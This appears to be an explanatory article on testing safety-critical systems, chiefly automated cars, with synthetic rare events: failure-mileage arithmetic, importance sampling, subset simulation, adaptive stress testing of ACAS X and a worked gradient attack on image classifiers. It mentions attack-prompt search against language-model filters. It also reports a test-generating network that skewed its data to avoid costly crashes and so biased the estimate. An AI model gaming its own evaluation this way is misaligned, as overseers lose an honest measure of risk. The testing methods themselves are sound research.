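# Synthetic rare-event inputs for testing safety-critical systems and their effect on ordinary performance

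## Why rare events are generated, and how ordinary performance can suffer

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. Aircraft controls and nuclear plant controllers are standard examples. Driving software, diagnostic tools and the safeguards around language models (programs that generate text in response to a user's request) are now also considered safety-critical. An automated car spends nearly all its time following other cars and stopping at lights, but much of the worry about it concerns rare events, such as meeting a wrong-way driver, which may happen only once in several years.

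A rare event is a situation that seldom occurs in use but accounts for a large share of serious harm. Recordings of normal operation contain few rare events, so engineers create generated events by using a simulator, searching for inputs that break the system, or using a generative model (a program that produces new images, text or movements resembling its training data). Ordinary performance, which research papers often call "clean", "standard" or "nominal" performance, is how well a system does on the mix of inputs it meets in use. Rare-case performance is how well it does on rare or adversarial inputs.

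Rare events are easy to confuse with adversarial inputs, which someone has chosen by optimisation to make a particular system fail. A tyre lying on a motorway is a rare event, but nobody chose it to make a car's software fail. A sticker pattern computed to hide a stop sign from one camera model is adversarial, and may never appear on a real road.

Developers use synthetic rare-event inputs in two training practices. Augmentation adds generated or altered examples to the training data. Adversarial training uses adversarial inputs that developers regenerate as the system changes, because an attack on an earlier version may not work on the current one.

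| Term | Driving | Medicine | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical system | Software that steers and brakes a car | A classifier that flags tumours on scans | A filter that screens requests for help with weapons |
| Rare event | A wrong-way driver on a slip road | An uncommon cancer in a screening programme | A capable user who seriously wants to make a pathogen |
| Adversarial input | Stickers computed to hide a stop sign | Tiny pixel changes computed to flip a diagnosis | A string of characters, found by search, that unlocks a forbidden answer |
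| Augmentation | Adding rendered fog to recorded camera frames | Pasting synthetic lesions into healthy scans | Adding paraphrased harmful requests to a filter's training set |
| Adversarial training | Searching for new dangerous cut-ins after each update, then training on them | Recomputing the pixel changes against the current classifier at each step | Searching for new attack prompts after each update, then training the model to refuse them |

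"Failure" also needs a careful definition. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to avoid an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether the car acted correctly depends on whom it endangered and which exceptions the rulebook contains. The paper replaces this yes-or-no verdict with a continuous measure of safety, typically the shortest time to collision during a run, and counts a run as a failure if the measure falls below a threshold.

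### Why waiting for failures does not work

The obvious way to find out whether a car is safe is to drive it and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long that would take.

Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile, and treat the miles as independent. The probability of getting through a single mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and the probability of getting through n miles without one is Rⁿ. Now suppose the car is exactly as dangerous as the benchmark it is supposed to beat. It could still produce a clean record over n miles by luck, with probability Rⁿ. A tester who wants confidence C that the true rate is below the benchmark has to drive until that luck has become unlikely enough, which means until Rⁿ = 1 − C. Solving for the distance gives

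n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so F = 0.0000000109. At 95% confidence the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −2.996. For a number this small ln(1 − F) is practically −F, so the denominator is −0.0000000109. The quotient is about 275 million miles, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need 12.5 years. (The handy version is that the failure-free distance is three divided by the failure rate.)

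A single death during the test would raise the required distance to roughly 435 million miles, by the binomial formula that Kalra and Paddock give for imperfect vehicles. They calculate that a fleet would have to record 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20%. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars.

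Stricter targets require even more test distance. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) uses a multiplier of 2.99 to 9.21 instead of three, with the upper end corresponding to 99.99% confidence. It also sets the tolerable rate of fatal perception failures at between a twentieth and a thousandth of the human fatality rate. Even at a twentieth, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to 5.5 billion.

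A decade later the death rate has hardly changed. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, which brings the requirement to 272 million miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, just short of that requirement.

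Waymo's record is not failure-free in the sense that Kalra and Paddock had in mind, because a single death anywhere in its mileage is enough to miss the 95% standard. The Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found one death in the crashes that Waymo reported between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him and drove off. It is hard to blame the robotaxi for that, but Waymo's own comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over all of Waymo's mileage, though this is a rough comparison because the national figure includes rural roads and freeways. The one reported death can't be compared with those three, because it comes from only one year of crashes. The French technology site Clubic, in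 *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, notes that the company still has too few miles to isolate fatal crashes in its statistics.

The formula also assumes one fixed system, whereas Waymo judges readiness anew for each software release candidate. Its fleet added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, a single version would have to stay unchanged for about sixteen months to accumulate 275 million miles of its own. The evidence came after the public had started riding in the cars, whereas the RAND exercise concerned evidence gathered before release.

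Road data are still useful for measuring injuries, which are common enough to count. The RAND figures give 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million failure-free miles would be enough. Waymo's results for injuries are statistically clear. By its own analysis, it has had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and about 3 crashes with serious injury or death where its human benchmark implies 58. But waiting for enough road data does not work for the rarest and worst outcomes. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, credit Kalra and Paddock with triggering the field's shift in 2017 to scenario-based testing, in which engineers choose or construct traffic situations and run the system through them. In December 2025, the security writer Bruce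 Schneier was still citing the RAND result, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, as a reason to look for measures beyond side-by-side crash comparisons.

The same formula works outside driving. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a hospital wants 95% confidence that a screening tool misses fewer than 5% of cases, it needs to test the tool on 59 patients with the disease and see no misses. Finding those patients means screening about 590,000 people. For language-model safeguards, the formula if anything understates the risk, because it assumes that failures are independent, and an attacker who finds one working prompt will reuse it and share it.

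### Rarity also starves training

A system that rarely encounters an event has little chance to learn from it. Liu and Feng (2022) describe this problem mathematically in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* and argue that it is common to driving, medical diagnosis and aerospace. At each small step of a neural network's training, the software computes how a slight change in the network's parameters would alter its score on each example in a batch, then averages these contributions and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Suppose that only a fraction ρ of the examples, the critical ones, carry any signal about safety. The contributions from the other examples cancel out on average, but each still adds noise.

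Liu and Feng prove that an average over all examples has at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate that keeps only the critical ones, where ρ is the fraction of examples that are critical. The proof assumes that the typical size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether it is critical. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times greater, and the noise overwhelms the training signal. This makes training on rare events alone appealing. Liu and Feng add that crashes alone may not be enough, because the system also needs examples of near-misses that it escaped safely.

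The theorem assumes that ordinary driving contributes nothing, on average, to the direction of learning. That is plausible at the start, if the car already handles everyday roads about as well as its training can make it. It may not remain true after a few thousand updates on rare events, because those updates change the parameters, and a training set without ordinary driving has no examples to correct any resulting loss in ordinary performance.

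### A test changes nothing until someone acts on it

Testing a driving system on generated events does not affect its everyday driving. Even if the system fails in 2,000 of 10,000 events, the test leaves its parameters and thresholds unchanged, so it will drive exactly as it would have without the test. A bad test can still waste money or give developers false confidence in the system.

Ordinary performance changes only when developers respond to the test results. They can retrain the system, shift a decision threshold, add a filter or restrict where the system operates, and each of these has different drawbacks.

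The effects of retraining are the hardest to predict. Retraining can alter every parameter, so behaviour may shift on inputs unrelated to the rare event, and the developer can find out how much only by measuring again.

A threshold is more transparent, because developers can work out the tradeoff between missed dangers and false alarms in advance from scores they already have. A car may brake when its estimate of danger exceeds some level, and lowering that level makes it brake for more real hazards but also for more shadows. In a clinic, a lower threshold means more biopsies for healthy people. Developers cannot eliminate the tradeoff, because predictors of rare danger are not good enough. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe existing methods as prone either to excessive caution or to overlooking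 dangerous events.

A filter blocks some of a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. With language models, the usual drawback is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose.

Restricting a system's operation can remove some of its uses without reducing its skill. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities, saying it needed to fix how its cars handle freeway construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix connected with freeway construction. The cars drove no worse on city streets afterwards, but passengers could no longer take them on the freeway.

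### Adding up the gain and the loss

Whether retraining on generated rare events is worthwhile depends on how often those events happen. In an invented example, a rare event occurs in 1 of 10,000 trips. Before retraining, the car fails in 20% of those encounters and in 0.010% of ordinary trips. Retraining lowers the failure rate to 5% in the rare event but raises it to 0.012% on ordinary trips.

| Expected failures per 10,000 trips | Before retraining | After retraining |
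|---|---|---|
| In the rare event (1 trip) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| In ordinary trips (9,999 trips) | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Total | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Total, with a rare failure counting ten times | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Improving the car's performance on the rare event fourfold has made it fail slightly more often overall. That increase is acceptable if the rare failures are fatal collisions and the ordinary ones are scraped bumpers. If each rare failure counts as ten ordinary ones, the small overall loss becomes a large gain.

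In general, let p be the share of trips that contain the rare event, r the failure rate in it, o the failure rate in ordinary trips, and w the number of ordinary failures that one rare failure is worth. The frequency-weighted risk per trip is

risk = (1 − p) × o + w × p × r.

Retraining pays when the weighted gain exceeds the loss:

w × p × (fall in r) > (1 − p) × (rise in o).

Break-even is where the two sides are equal. In the example that happens at w = 1.33, so a rare failure has to be only a third worse than an ordinary one for retraining to be worthwhile. With w at ten, ordinary failure could climb all the way to 0.025% before the gain disappeared. (With several kinds of event, the risk is the sum, over all of them, of frequency times failure rate times harm.)

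However, this result depends heavily on p. If w stays at ten but the event occurs in 1 of 100,000 trips instead of 1 of 10,000, retraining does net harm; the break-even frequency is about 1 in 75,000. Engineers choose how many events to generate, so p cannot be estimated from the generated events alone. It has to come from another source and is hard to estimate. The loss in ordinary performance is also easy to miss. A rise in the failure rate from 0.010% to 0.012% is one extra failure in 50,000 ordinary trips, too few for a modest test to detect. The value of w is a judgement about how bad different harms are, which no experiment can settle, and the people harmed because of retraining may not be the same people it protects.

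The example assumed that ordinary failure would rise. Researchers disagree about whether training on rare cases must cause this, and why. Some argue that the rise is unavoidable in at least some problems, because the cues that give the best ordinary accuracy are the same ones an adversary can manipulate. Others attribute it to too little data and poor training methods, which implies that it should shrink as both improve. A third explanation is that a model trained on data in which rare cases are common will assign them too high a probability in ordinary use, unless developers correct for it.

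## Sampling rare events so that their probability can be estimated

An engineer who generates 10,000 dangerous cut-ins and sees 300 crashes still doesn't know how often the car will crash on the road, because she chose how many cut-ins there would be. She can recover the crash rate if she also knows how much more common each cut-in was in her test than it is in traffic. She then counts each crash at a discount that offsets its inflated frequency. (Search methods that only look for failures skip this step, so they give no probability.)

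### Plain Monte Carlo

The simplest approach is to simulate ordinary traffic at random, run after run, and count the failures. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo estimation. Let P be the probability that a run fails and N the number of runs. Each run scores 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise, so a single score has variance P(1 − P), and the average of N scores has variance P(1 − P)/N. The relative error is the standard deviation of the estimate as a fraction of P:

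relative error = √((1 − P) / (N × P)).

When P is small, this is close to one over the square root of N × P, the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. If one run in a million fails, that means 100 million runs. At ten seconds of computing per run, a thousand processors would need twelve days. (Kalra and Paddock's formula asks for only three million failure-free runs at this rate, but it answers an easier question: whether the rate is below one in a million, rather than what it is.)

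### Importance sampling

Let x stand for everything random in a run, such as the positions and movements of other vehicles. Let f(x) be the probability density of x in ordinary traffic, which measures how common each value is, and let I(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is the average of I under f:

P = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx.

Now multiply and divide by another density, g, under which failures are common:

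P = ∫ I(x) × [f(x) / g(x)] × g(x) dx.

The value hasn't changed, but the right-hand side is now an average under g. The engineer can therefore draw her N runs from g, give each failure the weight W(x) = f(x)/g(x), and divide the total weight by N. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) sets out this derivation for vehicle testing. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions of the test, provided that every failure possible under f is also possible under g.

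For a worked example, let x be a single number: how abruptly another driver cuts in, in standard deviations from the average. Suppose x follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and the car crashes whenever x exceeds 4.75. The exact crash probability is 1.02 in a million. The engineer samples from a bell curve of the same width centred on 4.75, so that half of her runs crash. Dividing one density by the other gives

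W(x) = exp(4.75²/2 − 4.75x).

A crash at x = 4.75 counts as 1/79,000 of a crash. One at x = 5.75 counts as about 1/9,200,000, because the test inflates the frequency of the more extreme cut-in by a larger factor.

The number of runs she needs depends on how much the weighted scores vary. For a relative error e,

N = (M / P² − 1) / e²,

where M is the average of I(x) × W(x)² under g. In this example M equals exp(4.75²) times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 9.5, or 6.60 × 10⁻¹². P² is 1.034 × 10⁻¹², so M/P² is 6.38, and a relative error of 10% takes about 540 runs. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 98 million.

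The ideal g would produce only failures, in the same proportions as they occur on the road. Every weight would then equal P, and a single run would give the exact value of P. Building this distribution requires already knowing P, so in practice testers look for a g that is close to it.

### How the estimate can fail without warning

A test can produce more crashes and still give a worse estimate. Suppose the engineer centres her curve on 8 instead of 4.75. Then 99.9% of her runs crash, but only about 1 in 400 has x between 4.75 and 5.25, the range that contains 92% of real crashes. A test of 540 runs has a 27% chance of including no runs in that range, and the estimate is then usually more than ten times too low. She would need about 94,000 runs for 10% precision.

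Missing a whole group of failures is worse. Suppose the car also crashes when x is below −4.5, because an unusually hesitant driver leaves it stranded halfway through a merge. The true crash probability is now 4.4 in a million, and hesitant drivers account for more than three quarters of it. Sampling from a curve centred on 4.75 would produce such a driver in only about 1 in 10²⁰ runs. After 540 runs the engineer will get an estimate of about 1 in a million with an apparent error of 10%, and further runs will reduce the apparent error without correcting the estimate.

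*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) analyses such a case and notes that the estimate is still formally unbiased. If the engineer could repeat the test enough times, a hesitant driver with a weight of more than 100 trillion would eventually appear and raise the average to the correct value. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) warns that standard diagnostic checks may not reveal the error.

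To fix this, they use some runs to map the failures with a neural network, draw the boundary wide enough to include all of them, and estimate an upper bound on the failure probability. A weak network then makes the bound too high instead of too low. The guarantee assumes that a failure remains a failure when every input becomes more extreme in the same direction. The cut-in example violates this assumption unless the engineer treats abrupt and hesitant drivers separately. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) applies this kind of sampling to vehicle tests with many uncertain quantities.

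A missed group of failures does not always matter. If hesitant drivers caused crashes only below −6, they would add about a thousandth to the crash probability, and the engineer could ignore them. But their weights would be so large that the formula for N would give more than 10²² runs. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that standards based on variance can be too strict in cases like this. The mathematical point is fair, but an engineer who has never looked at hesitant drivers can't tell whether their crashes start at −4.5 or −6.

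### The cross-entropy method

Reuven Rubinstein developed the cross-entropy method to find a good sampling distribution automatically. With 10,000 runs per round, it would handle the original cut-in example like this:

1. Draw 10,000 runs from ordinary traffic and rank them by danger. The most dangerous 1% begin at about x = 2.33.
2. Average x over that 1%, which gives 2.67, and centre the sampling curve there.
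3. Draw another 10,000 runs from the new curve. The top 1% would begin at 4.99, which is beyond the real crash threshold, so use every run above 4.75.
4. Average x over those crashes, weighting each by f/g so that the result reflects ordinary traffic. This gives 4.95, the final centre.
5. Draw fresh runs from the final curve and estimate P with the usual weights.

The last step takes about 540 runs for 10% precision, on top of the 20,000 used to find the curve. Cross-entropy measures the mismatch between two distributions, and the averaging steps find the curve with the smallest mismatch to the perfect g. But the engineer still has to choose the family of curves, and a single narrow bell curve cannot cover both abrupt and hesitant drivers.

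### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, avoids the choice of a sampling curve. It treats a one-in-a-million event as six successive one-in-ten events:

P = Pr(x > t₁) × Pr(x > t₂, given x > t₁) × … × Pr(x > t₆, given x > t₅).

If each of the six factors is 0.1, their product is one in a million. In the cut-in example, the thresholds are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75.

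The engineer begins with 1,000 ordinary runs and keeps the 100 most dangerous, which sets the threshold t₁. She then needs more runs beyond t₁, distributed as they would be in ordinary traffic. To create one, she slightly changes one of the runs she kept. If the changed run falls short of t₁, she rejects it and keeps the original. Otherwise, she accepts it if it is more common in ordinary traffic than the original, and if it is less common, she accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of its density to the original's. (Statisticians call this Markov chain Monte Carlo.) Once she has 1,000 runs again, she keeps the 100 most dangerous and repeats the process until the next threshold would pass the failure point. She then counts the share of runs that fail.

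Six stages take 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs. Each stage has a relative error of about 9.5%, and six independent errors of that size combine to 23%, so reducing the error to 10% would take about 30,000 runs. In practice it would take more, because each new run resembles the one it came from. Subset simulation can also miss failures. If none of the early survivors resembles a hesitant driver, later stages are unlikely to produce one.

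### A highway test with about 500 random quantities

Importance sampling is much harder in real traffic, which has many random quantities. If the engineer shifts the curve for an irrelevant quantity by half a standard deviation, she needs about 30% more runs. These increases multiply, so a hundred such mistakes raise the number of runs by a factor of tens of billions.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* applied the cross-entropy method to this problem. The team simulated six vehicles on about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California. The system under test controlled one of them, the ego vehicle. To model the other drivers, the team trained several neural networks to imitate recorded highway traffic. Each run randomly drew the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, along with 404 parameters of the network that drove the other cars. To keep the weights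 manageable, the team limited how far the sampling distributions could move from ordinary traffic.

The resulting distribution boxed in the ego vehicle and raised the speed of the cars behind it by 20%. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain Monte Carlo. For a driving system that relied mainly on lidar (laser distance sensing), the team estimated how often the time to collision would drop to 0.14 seconds or less:

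| Method | Runs | Estimate per million runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |

Plain Monte Carlo would need about 2.5 times as many runs to reach the smaller standard error. However, this comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs that the algorithm used to find its sampling distribution. For this one estimate, the engineers would have got a more precise result by using all the runs for plain Monte Carlo.

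The published estimates also suggest that cross-entropy sampling may have missed some failures. The paper gives estimates at four danger thresholds for each of two driving systems. In seven of the eight cases, the cross-entropy estimate is lower than the one from the largest plain simulation, twice by about 2.5 standard errors. Runs that meet a stricter threshold also meet the looser ones, so the eight results are not independent, and chance could explain the pattern. But a sampling distribution that missed some failures would also make the estimates too low.

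### Altering one vehicle at a time

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) makes the problem smaller by leaving almost all of the traffic unchanged. Most crashes involve only one or two vehicles for a short time, so only the movements of those vehicles during that time are worth changing.

The simulated traffic follows frequencies recorded from drivers in Michigan. Every second, each surrounding vehicle picks one of 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration. For each action, the software multiplies its ordinary frequency by the estimated chance that it will lead to a crash with the ego vehicle, then adds up these products for each vehicle. The test alters only the behaviour of the vehicle with the highest total. With probability ε, that vehicle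 draws its action from the ordinary frequencies. Otherwise, it draws each action with probability proportional to that action's product.

The danger estimates come from simple stand-in models, because a tester may not know how the ego vehicle's software works. A poor stand-in slows the test but does not bias it, because every ordinary action can still happen as long as ε is above zero. A positive ε also limits the weights. With ε at 0.5, each altered moment can at most double a run's weight. The full weight is the product over all altered moments, of which there were only about six per mile.

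The researchers tested two driving models in runs of 400 metres. With the more aggressive model, 4.6% of runs in the altered traffic ended in a crash. After weighting, the estimated crash rate was about 1 in 6.2 million runs, or one crash per 1.54 million miles. Plain simulation gave the same rate within the precision of the test, and the rates also matched for each of five crash types. The plain simulation took 65 hours on 500 processor cores, while the simulation with altered traffic took a few seconds.

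### Removing uneventful moments from training

In the 2021 test, the researchers picked a constant value for ε. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) replaced the constant with a neural network that sets the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre at each critical moment. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's parameters according to the rewards its actions earn. The reward penalised crashes with large weights, because large weights make the estimate noisy. Runs without a crash earned no reward or penalty, so nearly all the training data was noise, the problem that Liu and Feng describe.

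The team solved this by removing uncritical states from the training data. A state is the arrangement of the vehicles at one moment, including their speeds. It is uncritical if nothing the surrounding vehicles could do next would change the expected chance of a crash. In practice, the team identified uncritical states using a cautious estimate of the crash risk over a short period, such as the next second, and joined the remaining states together. In one generated crash, a car cut in front of the ego vehicle and forced it to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes and caused the collision. The team removed the 28 uneventful time steps between the two moves. On a two-lane highway, they dropped 95.7% of runs entirely and 99.78% of all time steps.

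These cuts apply only to training, and the ego vehicle still drives through the uneventful stretches during the test. The training signal stays unbiased because all actions in an uncritical state have the same expected result, so their contributions average to zero. The crash estimate stays unbiased because each crash still has the weight f/g, although a badly trained network makes the estimate noisier.

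Despite that guarantee, the test silently underestimated the crash rate when the team generated the training data with the same network that they were training. Training penalised crashes with large weights, so the network could improve its score by generating data without them. The team fixed this by collecting the data under a constant rule, with a 1% probability of a dangerous manoeuvre at critical moments.

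The table compares the runs needed for a confidence interval of plus or minus 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: cautious model, 400 m highway | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021: aggressive model, 400 m highway | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| 2023: two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2023: three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
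| 2023: roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| 2023: real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| 2023: real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The claimed 100,000-fold speed-up comes from the test tracks, where a real Lincoln sedan drove among simulated cars and received their positions by radio instead of detecting them with its own sensors. The team used a simplified traffic model for these tests because the full model would have required around 10,000 laps. Checking the result would have taken 25 million laps, which was not feasible.

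The simulated speed-up of about 2,000 is more convincing, because the team compared the two-lane results with 234 million runs in ordinary traffic. Michigan Engineering (2023), the university's news service, described the gain as "thousands of times". The run counts exclude the computation used to train the network, but the team reused the network to test a second driving model and still got a speed-up of about 1,000. Newer research at the university, including a study of near misses that Michigan Engineering (2026) describes, uses rare events for training instead.

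### The estimate depends on the traffic model

"Unbiased" has a narrow meaning in these papers. Feng and colleagues define it as agreement, on average, with the simulated ordinary traffic. If that simulation misrepresents real drivers, the accelerated test will reach the wrong answer faster. (Whether the simulated sensors and physics match real ones is a further question.)

Small errors in the traffic model can greatly change the estimated crash probability. In the cut-in example, raising the standard deviation of x from 1 to 1.1 raises the probability from 1.0 to 7.9 in a million. A few hundred observed cut-ins might reveal that mistake. A few unusual drivers are much harder to notice. Suppose 1 driver in 10,000 is erratic, with a standard deviation of 3. The crash probability then rises to 6.7 in a million, yet a dataset of 10,000 drivers would contain only about one erratic driver.

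The 2021 highway model relied on about 14,000 recorded lane changes, all in daylight on dry roads. If a particular kind of lane change never appears among 14,000 independent examples, it could still account for up to 1 in 4,700 lane changes, at 95% confidence. But the model takes its probabilities directly from recorded frequencies, so an action that was never recorded in a given situation has a probability of zero. Importance sampling cannot correct this, because it only changes how often the simulation samples events that already have a nonzero probability in the model. The model also assumes that vehicles choose their actions independently at each step. Real drivers may all brake at once when they enter a bank of fog, and the model will greatly underestimate the probability of this.

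Engineers can check how much these assumptions matter by substituting a different f and recalculating the failure rate from the existing runs, because the traffic model affects the weights only through f. This works for changes in how common an event is, although large changes make the estimate noisy. Events that the original test could never produce still require new runs.

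## Searching for failures and generating dangerous inputs

A developer fixing a car's software needs an example of a failure that she can replay and study, and often doesn't need to know whether the software fails once in a million miles or once in ten million. Search methods look for such examples directly, without the extra calculations needed for an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

Engineers call this falsification. The alternative is formal verification, which proves that a mathematical model of the system can never reach a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) note in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that such proofs cover every case in the model but become unmanageable for large systems, so engineers often apply them to simplified models or to parts of a system. Falsification works on the full simulation, but a search that finds no failures generally doesn't prove that none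 exist.

Causing a crash is easy in a simulator that allows any event. Lee and colleagues describe an oncoming car that swerves across the line too late for anyone to avoid it. A useful search must therefore limit what it can do to the system, and search methods differ mainly in how they set that limit.

### The likeliest path to a failure

Adaptive stress testing limits the search by probability. Of all the ways to make a system fail, it looks for the most probable one.

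A program called the solver chooses what happens around the system, one time step at a time. It might choose a gust of wind, a pedestrian's next movement or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator applies these disturbances, lets the system respond, and returns the probability of the disturbances and whether a failure has occurred. The solver then uses reinforcement learning to improve its score. In simplified form, the scoring rule that Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set out is:

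- A step without a failure scores the logarithm of the probability of its disturbances. This is zero for a certain event and more negative for a less probable one.
- A run that reaches the time limit without a failure receives a large penalty, such as −100,000.
- A failure scores zero, the best possible score, and ends the run.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total score ranks failures by how probable the whole path is. Suppose a pedestrian makes three movements before a car hits him, each with a probability of 0.1. The score is 3 × ln(0.1), or −6.9. If two of the movements had a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.001, the score would be −8.3. The path with three mildly unusual movements therefore ranks higher, because it is four times as probable as the path with one extreme movement. Three movements with a probability of 0.9 would score −0.3, but if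 they didn't lead to a collision, the penalty would outweigh that advantage.

Koren and colleagues describe a test in which a car approaches a crosswalk from 35 metres away at 11.2 metres per second. The solver controls a pedestrian and the errors in the car's sensors. The solver rarely causes a collision early in the search, so its penalty also grows with the final distance between the car and the pedestrian, which teaches it to bring them closer.

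This test replaces the logarithm of the probability with a distance from average behaviour, measured in standard deviations. That can change which failure the solver returns. For example, one path might have four movements of one standard deviation each, and another might have one movement of three standard deviations and three average ones. If the movements follow a bell curve, the first path is about 12 times as probable, but the solver would return the second because its total distance is three instead of four.

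Koren and colleagues also note that no other failure can be more probable than the most likely one. The probability of that failure is therefore an upper limit for each failure path, but not for the overall failure rate. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a billion, ten million other paths that are almost as likely would add up to a failure rate of about 1%. The solver can also get stuck on a path that is more likely than similar paths but not the most likely overall, and then the limit is wrong even for single paths.

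### Stress-testing ACAS X

The best-known use of adaptive stress testing is on ACAS X, the successor to the collision-avoidance system TCAS, which also tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Lee and colleagues obtained prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration while ACAS X was still under development. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

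The simulator contained models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. The solver had no access to the simulator's full internal state, so it chose only the seeds for the random number generators. A seed is a starting number that always produces the same sequence of "random" values, so the team could replay each encounter from its list of seeds.

The team used Monte Carlo tree search to choose the seeds. This method builds a tree of possible choices, runs simulations from different branches, and records how well each branch scores. It then runs most simulations from the most promising branches, with a scoring bonus for those it has rarely tried. In a 2015 conference paper, Lee, Kochenderfer and Mengshoel reported that the method was much better than plain random simulation at finding near collisions, and also at finding probable ones.

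In one encounter the search found, two aircraft had to cross paths, and the pilots' responses to ACAS X's instructions brought the aircraft too close together. Testing the software alone would have missed this, because the danger came from the combination of instructions and responses.

Developers learn little about ACAS X from an encounter that would defeat any system. Lee and colleagues therefore also simulated ACAS X and TCAS in parallel and searched for the most likely encounters in which ACAS X failed but TCAS did not. Developers can use the same method to check whether a software update has introduced new failures. The team reported its results to the ACAS X developers, who could still change the system. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* applies the method to a prototype for small drones.

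### Changing an image pixel by pixel

Adaptive stress testing does not require knowledge of how the system works internally. A tester with full access to a neural network can search much faster, because she can calculate how each part of the input affects the error. Projected gradient descent uses this calculation to find a small change to an image that makes a classifier fail.

Let x₀ be the original image, y its correct label, and L the classifier's loss, a number that rises as its answer gets worse. The update rule is

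xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α × sign(∇L(xₖ, y))].

The gradient ∇L shows whether the loss would rise if a pixel became brighter or darker. The attack keeps only the sign of that answer and changes every pixel by the same small step, α, in the harmful direction. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. (The method is called "descent" although it climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

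Suppose a pixel in a picture of a stop sign has a brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, with a step size of α = 2 and a limit of ε = 8. If brightening the pixel keeps raising the loss, its value rises to 122, 124, 126 and then 128, where it stays. All the other pixels change at the same time. Testers usually repeat the attack from several random starting points within the limit, since one attempt may get stuck.

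Small changes can have a large effect because there are many of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of these values and every weight is plus or minus 0.001. Randomly raising or lowering each value by one level typically moves the score by about 0.4, because most of the changes cancel out. If an attacker matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, the changes add up and the score moves by about 150.

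The limit ε keeps the change hard to see, but it doesn't measure how often such an image occurs. Ordinary camera noise would almost never produce the pattern that the attack finds. This rarity doesn't matter when testing against attackers, who can produce the pattern on purpose. But a pixel limit is a poor choice for testing rare events, because fog changes many pixels by well over eight levels and is vastly more common than an optimised pattern of tiny changes.

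### Making traffic dangerous but plausible

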